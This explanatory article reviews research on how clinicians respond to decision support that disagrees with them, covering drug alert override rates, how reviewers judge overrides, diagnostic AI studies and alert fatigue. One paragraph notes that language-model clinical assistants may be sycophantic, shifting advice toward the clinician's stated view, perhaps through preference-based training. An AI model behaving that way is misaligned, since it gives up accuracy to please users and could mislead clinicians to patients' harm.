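# Clinician acceptance of decision support that disagrees with their own judgment

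## What clinical decision support is and what counts as disagreement

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a warning about a prescription, an estimate of risk or a suggested diagnosis. Most hospital clinicians encounter it in the electronic health record and the ordering software they use to prescribe. Researchers began work on diagnostic programs in the 1950s, but the large push came after 2000, when the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* estimated that preventable medical errors caused between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year. *What does it mean to provide decision support* (Richard, Mayag and colleagues, 2020) traces many hospital reminders and alert systems to the government policies that followed.

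Clinical decision support aims to prevent errors, and its advice can do that only when it differs from what the clinician would otherwise have done. Advice that matches the clinician's plan may be reassuring, but it does not change the decision. How well decision support works therefore depends heavily on what clinicians do when it contradicts them.

### Kinds of decision support

The drug alert is probably the most familiar kind of decision support. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes an interruptive alert at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. When a physician orders codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy, a warning halts the order until she either agrees with the warning or overrides it and picks a reason. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With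 a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) describes a passive alert at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where a line of text appears before the physician confirms the order and she can continue without responding. Passive alerts are less disruptive but easier to miss. In the usability study *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 providers did not quickly notice the non-interruptive version.

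A risk calculator turns a patient's data into a probability or a prognosis. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, tested one for advanced lung cancer. The calculator uses routine clinical and blood data to predict whether immunotherapy will control the disease and how long the patient will live.

Image readers classify or mark a scan or photograph. A team at the German Cancer Research Center built one that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and shows an explanation with each result.

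Programs that suggest a list of diagnoses are much older. INTERNIST-1, from the 1970s, suggested diagnoses based on the physician's answers to questions about the patient's symptoms. DXplain, from the 1980s, was still in use in 2020. Critics called this approach the "Greek Oracle" model because it treated the computer as a source of answers for the physician to follow. The model fell out of favor in the late 1980s, though Richard and colleagues see a partial return to it after 2000.

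The newest kind is the clinical assistant, which runs on a language model and takes questions in ordinary language. A hospital physician might describe a feverish patient with a penicillin allergy, name the antibiotic she has in mind and ask whether it is a good choice. Her question includes her own view, and if she dislikes the answer she can object and receive another one. A conventional drug alert, by contrast, follows a rule that produces the same warning whatever the prescriber thinks.

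In the United States, the clinician's ability to disagree matters legally. A 2016 law excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets this provision for manufacturers. One of the law's conditions, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, is that the software must be meant to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

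### Who asks, and when the advice arrives

Some decision support appears without being requested, and some answers a clinician's question. The prescriber in Birmingham has already chosen a drug when the allergy warning appears, so the warning conflicts with a decision. A physician who types a question to a clinical assistant may not have settled on an answer. A refusal therefore means different things in the two cases. Clinicians can dismiss an unrequested warning without having any opinion about its content, but someone who asks a question will usually read the reply before rejecting it.

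The timing of the advice also matters. A radiologist may see the software's marks on a scan from the outset, or only after she has written down her own reading. According to Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, a training resource for the English health service, early advice makes automation bias more likely. Automation bias means following the system when the clinician's own information, properly used, would have shown it to be wrong. If the output looks plausible, she may stop searching for evidence against it. Late advice makes her more likely to reject a correct output without due thought.

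People interviewed for Health Education England suggested that clinicians should record an opinion first, then see the advice, then record whether they have changed their minds. Breast screening already has such a procedure. Readers examine the mammograms separately, a set arbitration process settles their disagreements, and software can serve as the second reader.

Whether researchers can observe a disagreement also depends on whether the clinician sees the advice before or after making her own judgment. If the advice comes first, she may never fully form an opinion of her own to compare with it. Researchers must then estimate what she would have decided, for instance from the decisions of similar clinicians who worked without the system.

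### Disagreement, override and acceptance

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, define disagreement as a situation in which a system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action. They acknowledge that the word can make software sound like a person with opinions, which they do not intend. The definition needs a small extension to cover advice given before the clinician has formed a judgment. Such advice counts as disagreement if it differs from the judgment the clinician would have formed alone.

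An override occurs when a clinician goes ahead with an order or decision after the system has advised against it. The override is appropriate if expert reviewers, given the patient's record, judge it to be clinically right. The acceptance rate is the share of a system's recommendations, right or wrong, that clinicians follow, so a high rate doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad. In the lung cancer study, for example, physicians adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions about disease control, while the lung specialists among them followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones.

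Computer logs can also record an override as an acceptance. Park and colleagues examined 382 alerts about 20 medications whose alerts physicians frequently overrode. The logs recorded 200 overrides and 182 acceptances. Reviewers then read the patients' records and counted an alert as overridden if the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. By that definition, physicians overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, so in at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances they had dropped the order and then placed it again.

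Other cases are harder to fit to the definitions. Suppose that a patient's record lists an opioid allergy, that the patient has since taken the same opioid without harm, and that the physician dismisses the warning. This is an override, but only a narrow disagreement, because the physician need not dispute the record and is relying on a fact that the alert's rule leaves out. Such cases may be very common. In the Birmingham data for 2023, the patient had already received the drug in 70% of 101,492 allergy alerts, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues treat this as presumed tolerance, since a past dose does not prove that the patient tolerated it. They also acknowledge that physicians may override most such alerts automatically, whatever the patient's history.

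An alert that the physician closes unread is harder to classify. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert in a Singapore hospital that reminded physicians to assess whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Physicians dismissed 13% of the 66,049 alerts in under one second, too fast to have read the text. Many studies would count these dismissals as overrides, even though a physician who has not read the advice has neither weighed it nor expressed a view of it. But the reminder returned every time a physician opened the record without having answered it, so some of those who closed it at once may have considered the question earlier.

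Clinicians can also follow a suggestion in part. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. The system recommends full-dose anticoagulation (blood thinners), but the physician prefers close monitoring without treatment. After seeing the recommendation, she prescribes a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. A log that allows only "accepted" and "overridden" would probably show an override, although the advice changed her decision. For numerical judgments, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how far the clinician moves toward the advice, called the weight of advice.

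### What can follow from a disagreement

The possibilities are easiest to see when a diagnosis has only two answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole. If clinician and system differ, exactly one of them is right, and the clinician either changes her mind or does not. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, a response to a critique of the German melanoma study, published counts for 109 physicians. The physicians diagnosed images of skin lesions on their own and, in a separate session at least two weeks away, with the system's diagnosis and explanation. The two sides disagreed in 505 of 1,508 readings:

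| | Physician keeps own diagnosis | Physician changes diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, system wrong | 82 (correct diagnosis kept) | 64 (correct diagnosis lost) |
| Physician wrong, system right | 160 (error kept) | 199 (error corrected) |

The system was right in 359 of the 505 disagreements, or 71%. The physicians adopted its diagnosis in 263, correcting 199 errors and introducing 64. The term "acceptance" can also be applied loosely to all 1,508 readings. The final diagnosis matched the system's in 79% of them, mostly because the physician and the system had agreed from the start. Among the disagreements alone, the figure is 52%.

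Some of the changes in diagnosis may have had nothing to do with the advice. In 58 readings, a physician abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the system's. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might be the cause, but people who look at the same picture twice, weeks apart, do not always give the same answer.

How often a system is right when it disagrees with a clinician depends on the accuracy of both. For example, a clinician might be right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a system in 90, with independent errors, meaning that neither is more likely to err on a case the other gets wrong. The system alone is then right in 18 cases (90% of the clinician's 20 errors), and the clinician alone is right in 8 (80% of the system's 10 errors). They disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69%. If the system were right in only 60 cases, the clinician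 alone would be right in 32 and the system alone in 12, so the system would be right in 27% of their 44 disagreements.

In general, if the clinician's accuracy is *c* and the system's is *s*, the chance that the system is right, given a disagreement, is

*s*(1 − *c*) / [*s*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*)]

which exceeds one half exactly when the system is the more accurate of the two.

A system's higher accuracy does not mean that a clinician should always yield to it. If she always yields, her accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but she loses 8 correct diagnoses of her own in every 100 cases. If she never yields, she stays at 80% and the system has no effect. If she could always tell which side was right, she would reach 98%, since both are wrong in only 2 cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) notes that the side with higher overall accuracy gets more answers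 right, but not necessarily all the ones the other side gets right.

In practice, physicians' and systems' errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the melanoma data, both were wrong in 150 readings, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. This overlap makes disagreements rarer and, when the system is more accurate than the physician, makes the system more likely to be right in those that remain. It also makes agreement less reassuring than it seems.

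Averages also hide differences between clinicians. The melanoma system was right in 104 of its 128 disagreements with the least accurate physicians, but in only 13 of 39 with the most accurate. The grouping used accuracy on these same cases, which exaggerates the contrast. The 15 most accurate physicians made 38 wrong diagnoses with the system and 26 without it. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them, though a majority of specialists is more likely to be right than one clinician working alone.

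So neither deferring to the system nor overruling it is always right. Pozzi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for different reasons. They object to routine deference because the system may lack evidence that the clinician has, such as the patient's appearance and fears, and to routine overruling because it loses whatever the system could add. Calling in another physician won't resolve every disagreement either, because some conditions, such as a clot in the lung, need prompt treatment, and the second physician may propose yet another plan.

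All of this assumes that the system's advice does not shift toward the clinician's opinion. That assumption is less safe when a clinician's question to an assistant reveals her opinion, because the model may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. One possible cause is preference-based training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate or choose more highly. If people favor answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree.

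## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right to

Ordering software logs each drug alert and what the prescriber did next, so researchers know more about overrides of drug alerts than about refusals of any other kind of advice.

Poly and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The 46.2% figure is doubtful because it comes from their entry for a 793-bed teaching hospital where Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts.

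*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint covering 44 studies, estimates that clinicians override an average of 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An earlier meta-analysis put the average at 90%. Rates in the individual studies range from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average would help much in predicting the rate at a particular hospital.

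Clinicians can also leave decision support unused without refusing any advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 trials in which use was voluntary. Clinicians used the systems on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). This "uptake" is not an acceptance rate, because a physician who opens a risk calculator and rejects its estimate still counts as a user, and one who never opens it has not disagreed with its advice. The trials also measured use differently. Some counted the alerts that clinicians answered, some the patients for whom they used the system, and some the clinicians who had used it at least once, so it is unsurprising that almost all the variation between trials (99.9%) was more than chance would produce.

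Only 55 of the 443 trials that otherwise qualified reported uptake. A 2011 reporting guideline for trials of digital health tools made little difference, with 11.9% of trials reporting uptake up to that year and 13.2% afterward. Few trials report it, probably partly because most test whether care improved, which researchers can measure without knowing who used the system. Measuring uptake also requires counting the times clinicians could have used the system but did not, which is harder than counting clicks. Developers co-authored the reports of 48 of the 55 trials and have little reason to publicize low use, so true average uptake may be below 34%.

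### Differences between types of alert

Before their hospital study, Nanji and colleagues studied outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers placed 2,004,069 medication orders and received 157,483 alerts, about 8 for every 100 orders. They overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 52.6%. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

So prescribers overrode about half of the alerts and were right to do so about half of the time. Both averages hide large differences between types of alert, which Poly and colleagues set out in their review:

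| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a drug from the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |
| Recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Interaction between two drug classes | 69.7% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
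| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Interaction between a drug and a drug class | 24.4% | 88% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital could not have detected this difference from override rates alone.

The information behind each alert is part of the explanation. Allergy alerts depend on record entries that may be out of date. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analyzed more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for hospital patients and 77% of those for outpatients. Reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug, as in Birmingham. A kidney alert usually draws on a measurement of the patient's current kidney function, which is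 harder to dismiss.

How the software handles ordinary orders also affects override rates. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4,446,730 alerts at two Riyadh hospitals over two and a half years. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A physician who wants to give 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to combine tablets of different strengths, which can set off several duplicate warnings. Inpatient orders generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs.

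The share of overrides judged appropriate also varies between studies of the same type of alert. Allergy overrides were the type most often judged appropriate in the American studies and the type least often judged appropriate in Riyadh, where reviewers approved of 23 of 37 overrides for one kind of allergy alert and 16 of 37 for another. In the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, the share of drug interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

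### How reviewers decide that an override was right

In most of these studies, a group of physicians, pharmacists or nurses first writes criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and earlier research, and revises them until everyone agrees. Reviewers then judge each case by comparing the patient's record with the criteria, and settle their differences by discussion.

The criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate can be very specific. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. The reviewers classed overrides for some combinations as inappropriate whatever reason the prescriber gave. One was sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. For the remaining overrides, they checked whether the prescriber's stated reason was valid. If the prescriber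 had promised to monitor a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, they looked for a blood test within two weeks. If the prescriber had written that the patient already tolerated the combination, they checked that five half-lives of the newer drug had passed (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose).

The criteria for an appropriate override can change the result a great deal. On the first screening, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) counted as appropriate. But records showed that the prescriber had done what the override reason implied in only 214 of those 338. Requiring this follow-through lowers the appropriate share to 43%. The outpatient study in the table above covers the same three years and shares several researchers, yet its figure for drug interactions is 12%. The gap may partly reflect a misprint, since the review gives the same 12% for kidney alerts, but different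 criteria could also explain it.

Researchers usually report how well two reviewers agree as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Poly and colleagues found excellent agreement, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. Alsaidan and colleagues reported 0.71 for overrides. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts in the emergency department in Seoul and found a kappa of 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well.

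The low kappa is compatible with high agreement between reviewers. If two reviewers each approve of 92% of responses, they will agree on about 85% by chance alone, so even 89% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.28. High values also warrant some caution, because reviewers who apply the same written rule will tend to agree whether or not the rule is good. Reviewers can also judge only from the record, so they may wrongly judge a response inappropriate when the physician had a sound reason but didn't write it down.

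The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend as much on which overrides are reviewed as on the criteria used. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found 45.4% of overrides appropriate at an academic health center. Their sample included all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts, almost none of them appropriate, and only 371 of the 15,125 others, of which 68.7% were appropriate. Overrides of the most severe alerts made up a third of the sample but only about 1% of all overrides. If the sample were reweighted to match the center's actual mix, roughly 68% of overrides would have been appropriate.

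### Why the override rate alone is a poor measure

Suppose a hospital's system produces 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern a real, avoidable harm. The other 950 are false alarms. A perfect clinician accepts the 50 and overrides the 950, so her override rate is 95%. A second clinician accepts 100 alerts, 30 of them real. His override rate is lower, at 90%, but he lets 20 dangerous orders through.

| | Real dangers accepted | False alarms accepted | Override rate | Overrides that are appropriate | Dangerous orders let through |
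|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect clinician | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts 100 alerts, 30 of them real | 30 | 70 | 90% | 97.8% | 20 |
| Accepts 50 alerts, all false alarms | 0 | 50 | 95% | 94.7% | 50 |
| Overrides everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% | 50 |

The override rate measures neither stubbornness nor safety, because a clinician who responds correctly to every alert can have the same rate as one who gets every important alert wrong. The share of overrides that are appropriate does not help much either. Where 95% of alerts are false alarms, a clinician who overrides every alert without reading it will be right in 95% of those overrides.

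The arithmetic is general. If a share *p* of alerts are real, and the clinician accepts a fraction *h* of the real ones and *f* of the false alarms, then

override rate = 1 − [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When *p* is small, *h* hardly affects the result, although *h* is what matters for patient safety. To estimate *h*, researchers must review both the alerts that clinicians accepted and those they overrode, but most studies of appropriateness review only overrides.

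Park and colleagues judged alerts and physicians' responses separately, and found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Overriding only the other 354 would have produced an override rate of 92.7%, and the actual rate was 92.9%. Reviewers also judged 92.4% of the responses appropriate. Yet the physicians overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and followed some that they should have dismissed. These errors nearly cancelled out in the override rate.

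The sample covered only frequently overridden alerts, so other alerts may be better. The relevance judgments are also uncertain. When reviewers applied the same framework to 487 alerts about patients with kidney injury, they agreed on whether the alert was appropriate in 85% of cases, according to *High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* in the trade publication HealthExec.

Real dangers may be rarer than the 5% in the example. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a study of five Australian hospitals, found 37,229 potential interactions in the charts of more than 2,000 patients, and 200 of them, or 0.5%, harmed the patient. The share of alerts that matter could differ from 0.5%, because a combination can be dangerous without doing harm on a given occasion, and some of these interactions would never have set off an alert.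 But if only 5 alerts in 1,000 mattered, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would override 99.5% of them.

### Overrides and harm to patients

Five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined adverse drug events (injuries from a medication), and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. The most detailed study followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, then looked for injuries among patients who had received the drug.

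One study found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. The two rates are unweighted averages across five types of alert, so 21 overrides of alerts about older patients count as much as about 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0 per 100, nearly the same ratio.

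Edrees and colleagues found a smaller difference. When the patient received the drug, adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), an earlier study of intensive care, drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Its reviewers found only 7 adverse events in their sample, again more often after inappropriate overrides.

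It is harder to say how much of this harm the overrides caused. In the Boston study, 52 of the 56 events were only "possible" ones, meaning that the patient's illness could also explain them. Many were a lengthened QT interval on a heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but may never lead to one. The only life-threatening event occurred in a patient whose QT interval was already long on admission. A clinician overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's HIV drug. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, and the reviewers thought the drugs were possibly to blame.

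As that case also shows, patients who were already at risk were more likely to end up in the inappropriate group, because the criteria took their original QT interval into account. Some of them would have come to harm even if the clinician had heeded the alert. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care, perhaps partly because those patients were sicker. Adjusting for age, sex and a severity score reduces this problem with the comparison but probably does not remove it.

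Override reasons that sound appropriate can also be wrong. Poly and colleagues describe a clinician who overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin, recording that the patient had taken it before without a reaction. The patient developed a patchy rash.

### Poor alerts or poor listening

A high override rate may mean that most alerts are useless and clinicians are right to dismiss them. It may also mean that clinicians dismiss advice they should take because of overconfidence, haste or alert fatigue, in which seeing many alerts makes them lastingly less responsive to worthwhile ones.

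Trials of patient outcomes cannot easily separate these explanations, because patients are no better off whether an alert is useless or is good but goes unread. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts had a modest effect on prescribing (odds ratio 2.08), but the fall in the adverse interactions they targeted was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). This interval includes both a useful benefit and some harm.

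Other kinds of alert may do better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that prescribing improved in all four studies that isolated the effect of allergy alerts, but in only five of the ten that did so for interaction alerts. Clinicians must act on at least some alerts for prescribing to improve. Most of the 69 studies, however, did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. Syrowatka and colleagues, who reviewed 34 articles, have moderate confidence that drug-related decision support reduces medication errors and low confidence that it prevents injuries.

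Better evidence comes from comparing different alerts at the same hospital. Brigham and Women's replaced its own record system with a commercial one in May 2015. The old system's alerts had been refined for years, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold after the switch. In intensive care, clinicians overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts under the old system, and 27% of those overrides were appropriate. Under the new system, they overrode 97.1%, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides probably rose because the alerts had become worse, not because clinicians had become better judges of kidney function. About half of the new kidney overrides that reviewers examined concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active alerts, and the researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant.

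In the same units, clinicians using the new system overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Clinicians who had stopped reading alerts altogether would be unlikely to respond so differently to two kinds of alert. However, logged acceptances can include orders that physicians later place again, as happened in Seoul.

Clinicians sometimes wrongly override even carefully designed alerts. The primary care practices that Slight and colleagues studied used about 5,000 drug interaction rules that experts had reviewed and pruned to reduce false alarms. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for interactions likely to cause serious injury. That is well below the pooled average, which fits the idea that clinicians accept better alerts more often. But nearly a third of the overrides in the sample were inappropriate, and prescribers who promised to monitor the patient did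 so in only 43 of 121 cases. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the average prescriber may well do better.

The most severe interaction alerts in the study by Edrees and colleagues are stronger evidence that clinicians dismiss warnings they should heed. The hospital had once treated these drug combinations as "hard stops," which do not let the prescriber proceed. When the new system allowed overrides, clinicians overrode 87.3% of these alerts, compared with 95.8% of the other high-priority ones, so severity made only a small difference. Reviewers approved of 0.5% of the overrides, or one in 193. Their criteria probably allowed few exceptions for combinations that experts had already decided to forbid, but even much more lenient criteria would leave many bad overrides.

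The reasons clinicians enter are weaker evidence of whether an override was right. In Riyadh, physicians typed an explanation for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh." These entries suggest that the physicians resented the text box or were in a hurry, but they don't show that the overrides were wrong. Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79.5% of the overrides in their reviewed sample appropriate.

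The most direct test is whether clinicians respond differently to relevant and irrelevant alerts. In the Seoul logs, when repeat orders are counted as overrides, physicians heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%) and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones (4%). Without that correction, they seemed not to distinguish between the two, since 7% of the overridden alerts and 7.7% of the apparently accepted ones were relevant. The corrected figures suggest that physicians could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to a considerable extent but still overrode more than half of the relevant ones. In that department, at least, most overrides happened because the alerts were irrelevant, but the dangerous overrides were failures to heed good advice.

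Ignored alerts are only part of the problem, so making alerts harder to override does not necessarily solve it. One randomized trial in the review of 69 studies tested a nearly hard stop against prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. The alert changed prescribing, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others had their warfarin stopped by mistake, so the researchers ended the trial early.

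## What alert fatigue is and how it differs from disagreement

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue but rarely say how they would know it was present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one with an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether clinicians are fatigued. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which is a suspected cause of fatigue, not fatigue itself. Other researchers include high override rates in the definition of alert fatigue, as *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) does.

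### A lasting fall from a baseline

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences. The baseline matters because clinicians who ignored an alert from its first day have not grown tired of it. The fall has to last because a hard week or a winter surge of patients can lower the rate temporarily. The proposal is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

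One difficulty with measuring alert fatigue by the share of appropriate responses is that dismissing a false alarm also counts as appropriate. Suppose that 50 of a clinician's 1,000 alerts concern a real danger. At first she accepts 40 of those 50 and dismisses 850 of the 950 false alarms, so 890 of her responses (89%) are appropriate. A year later she overrides every alert without reading it. Now 950 of her responses (95%) are appropriate, although she has dismissed all 50 alerts about real dangers. The measure works better if researchers count only the alerts that deserve action. Alert fatigue is then a lasting fall in clinicians' response to those alerts, caused by exposure to many alerts.

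A high override rate at one moment cannot establish alert fatigue, because it does not show where the rate started or how many of the alerts warranted a response. Even a rise in the rate is ambiguous. After Brigham and Women's Hospital changed its software, overrides of kidney alerts rose, but so did the share of overrides that were appropriate. The rate can also depend on when an alert appears. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, a small study of 119 alerts at an English hospital, found that prescribers were less likely to override an alert about preventing blood clots when it appeared outside ward rounds.

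Ray and colleagues suggest a rough check for alert fatigue: whether clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate, as they probably would if they had stopped paying attention. The outpatient prescribers in Nanji and colleagues' study did not, so some of their bad overrides may have come from misjudging the danger or from poorly designed alerts. In that case, showing fewer alerts might not help and could remove some that patients need.

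The check can miss fatigue that is limited to one kind of alert. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. The doctors typically described growing tired of particular alerts rather than of alerts in general.

Repeated measurement would be more convincing, but it is rare. An earlier review by the same group, *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 hospital studies, few of which evaluated a system at more than one point in time. It excluded another 196 papers because they did not report how long the system had been in use. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed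 106 trials. Only about 15% of those that tested alerts measured fatigue or asked users about it, and only six of the 106 mentioned whether clinicians were also using other decision support.

### Overload, repetition and false alarms

The simplest explanation of alert fatigue is overload. A clinician with a complicated patient, little time and five alerts on the screen may be unable to pick out the one that matters. If overload is the cause, she should respond to alerts better on a quieter day.

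Another explanation is desensitization, in which even an accurate alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians may also learn from experience that most alerts are false. Psychologists have found that people tend to respond to a signal about as often as it is correct, a pattern called probability matching. The Seoul emergency physicians roughly fit this pattern, since they heeded about as many alerts as were relevant. But they heeded relevant alerts more often than irrelevant ones, so they had not simply become less responsive to all alerts.

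Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitization, using records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. To test overload, the researchers compared clinicians' acceptance rates with how many patients and visits they had, how ill their patients were, how many alerts they received per visit and how many of those alerts were repeats. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. To test desensitization, they tracked acceptance of new reminders from launch, expecting it to peak early and then decline.

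Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept reminders. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82), and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The results for the drug alerts themselves were less informative because clinicians accepted under 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

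Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, showed an early peak and then a drop, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Two others showed a slow rise for six months and then a slow decline, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

These results support alert overload more than desensitization, but not decisively. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 a year, so they may have become numb to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. The overload analysis mainly compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot show that any of them had declined over time.

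The finding about repeated reminders could also reflect disagreement. When a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of a later override was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when she had accepted it. A clinician who had a good reason to refuse a reminder in March may well have the same reason in June. A difference in judgment, rather than fatigue, may also explain why nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts from the same software. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer more on drugs because they have less training in pharmacology.

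*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), a later study, comes closer to measuring alert fatigue as a fall from a baseline. It followed one alert at UCLA's clinics from September 2017 to February 2021, across 418 physicians and 55,649 visits. The alert appeared, without interrupting the physician, when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. At first, physicians responded to it in 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate for the depression alert then declined gradually over many months.

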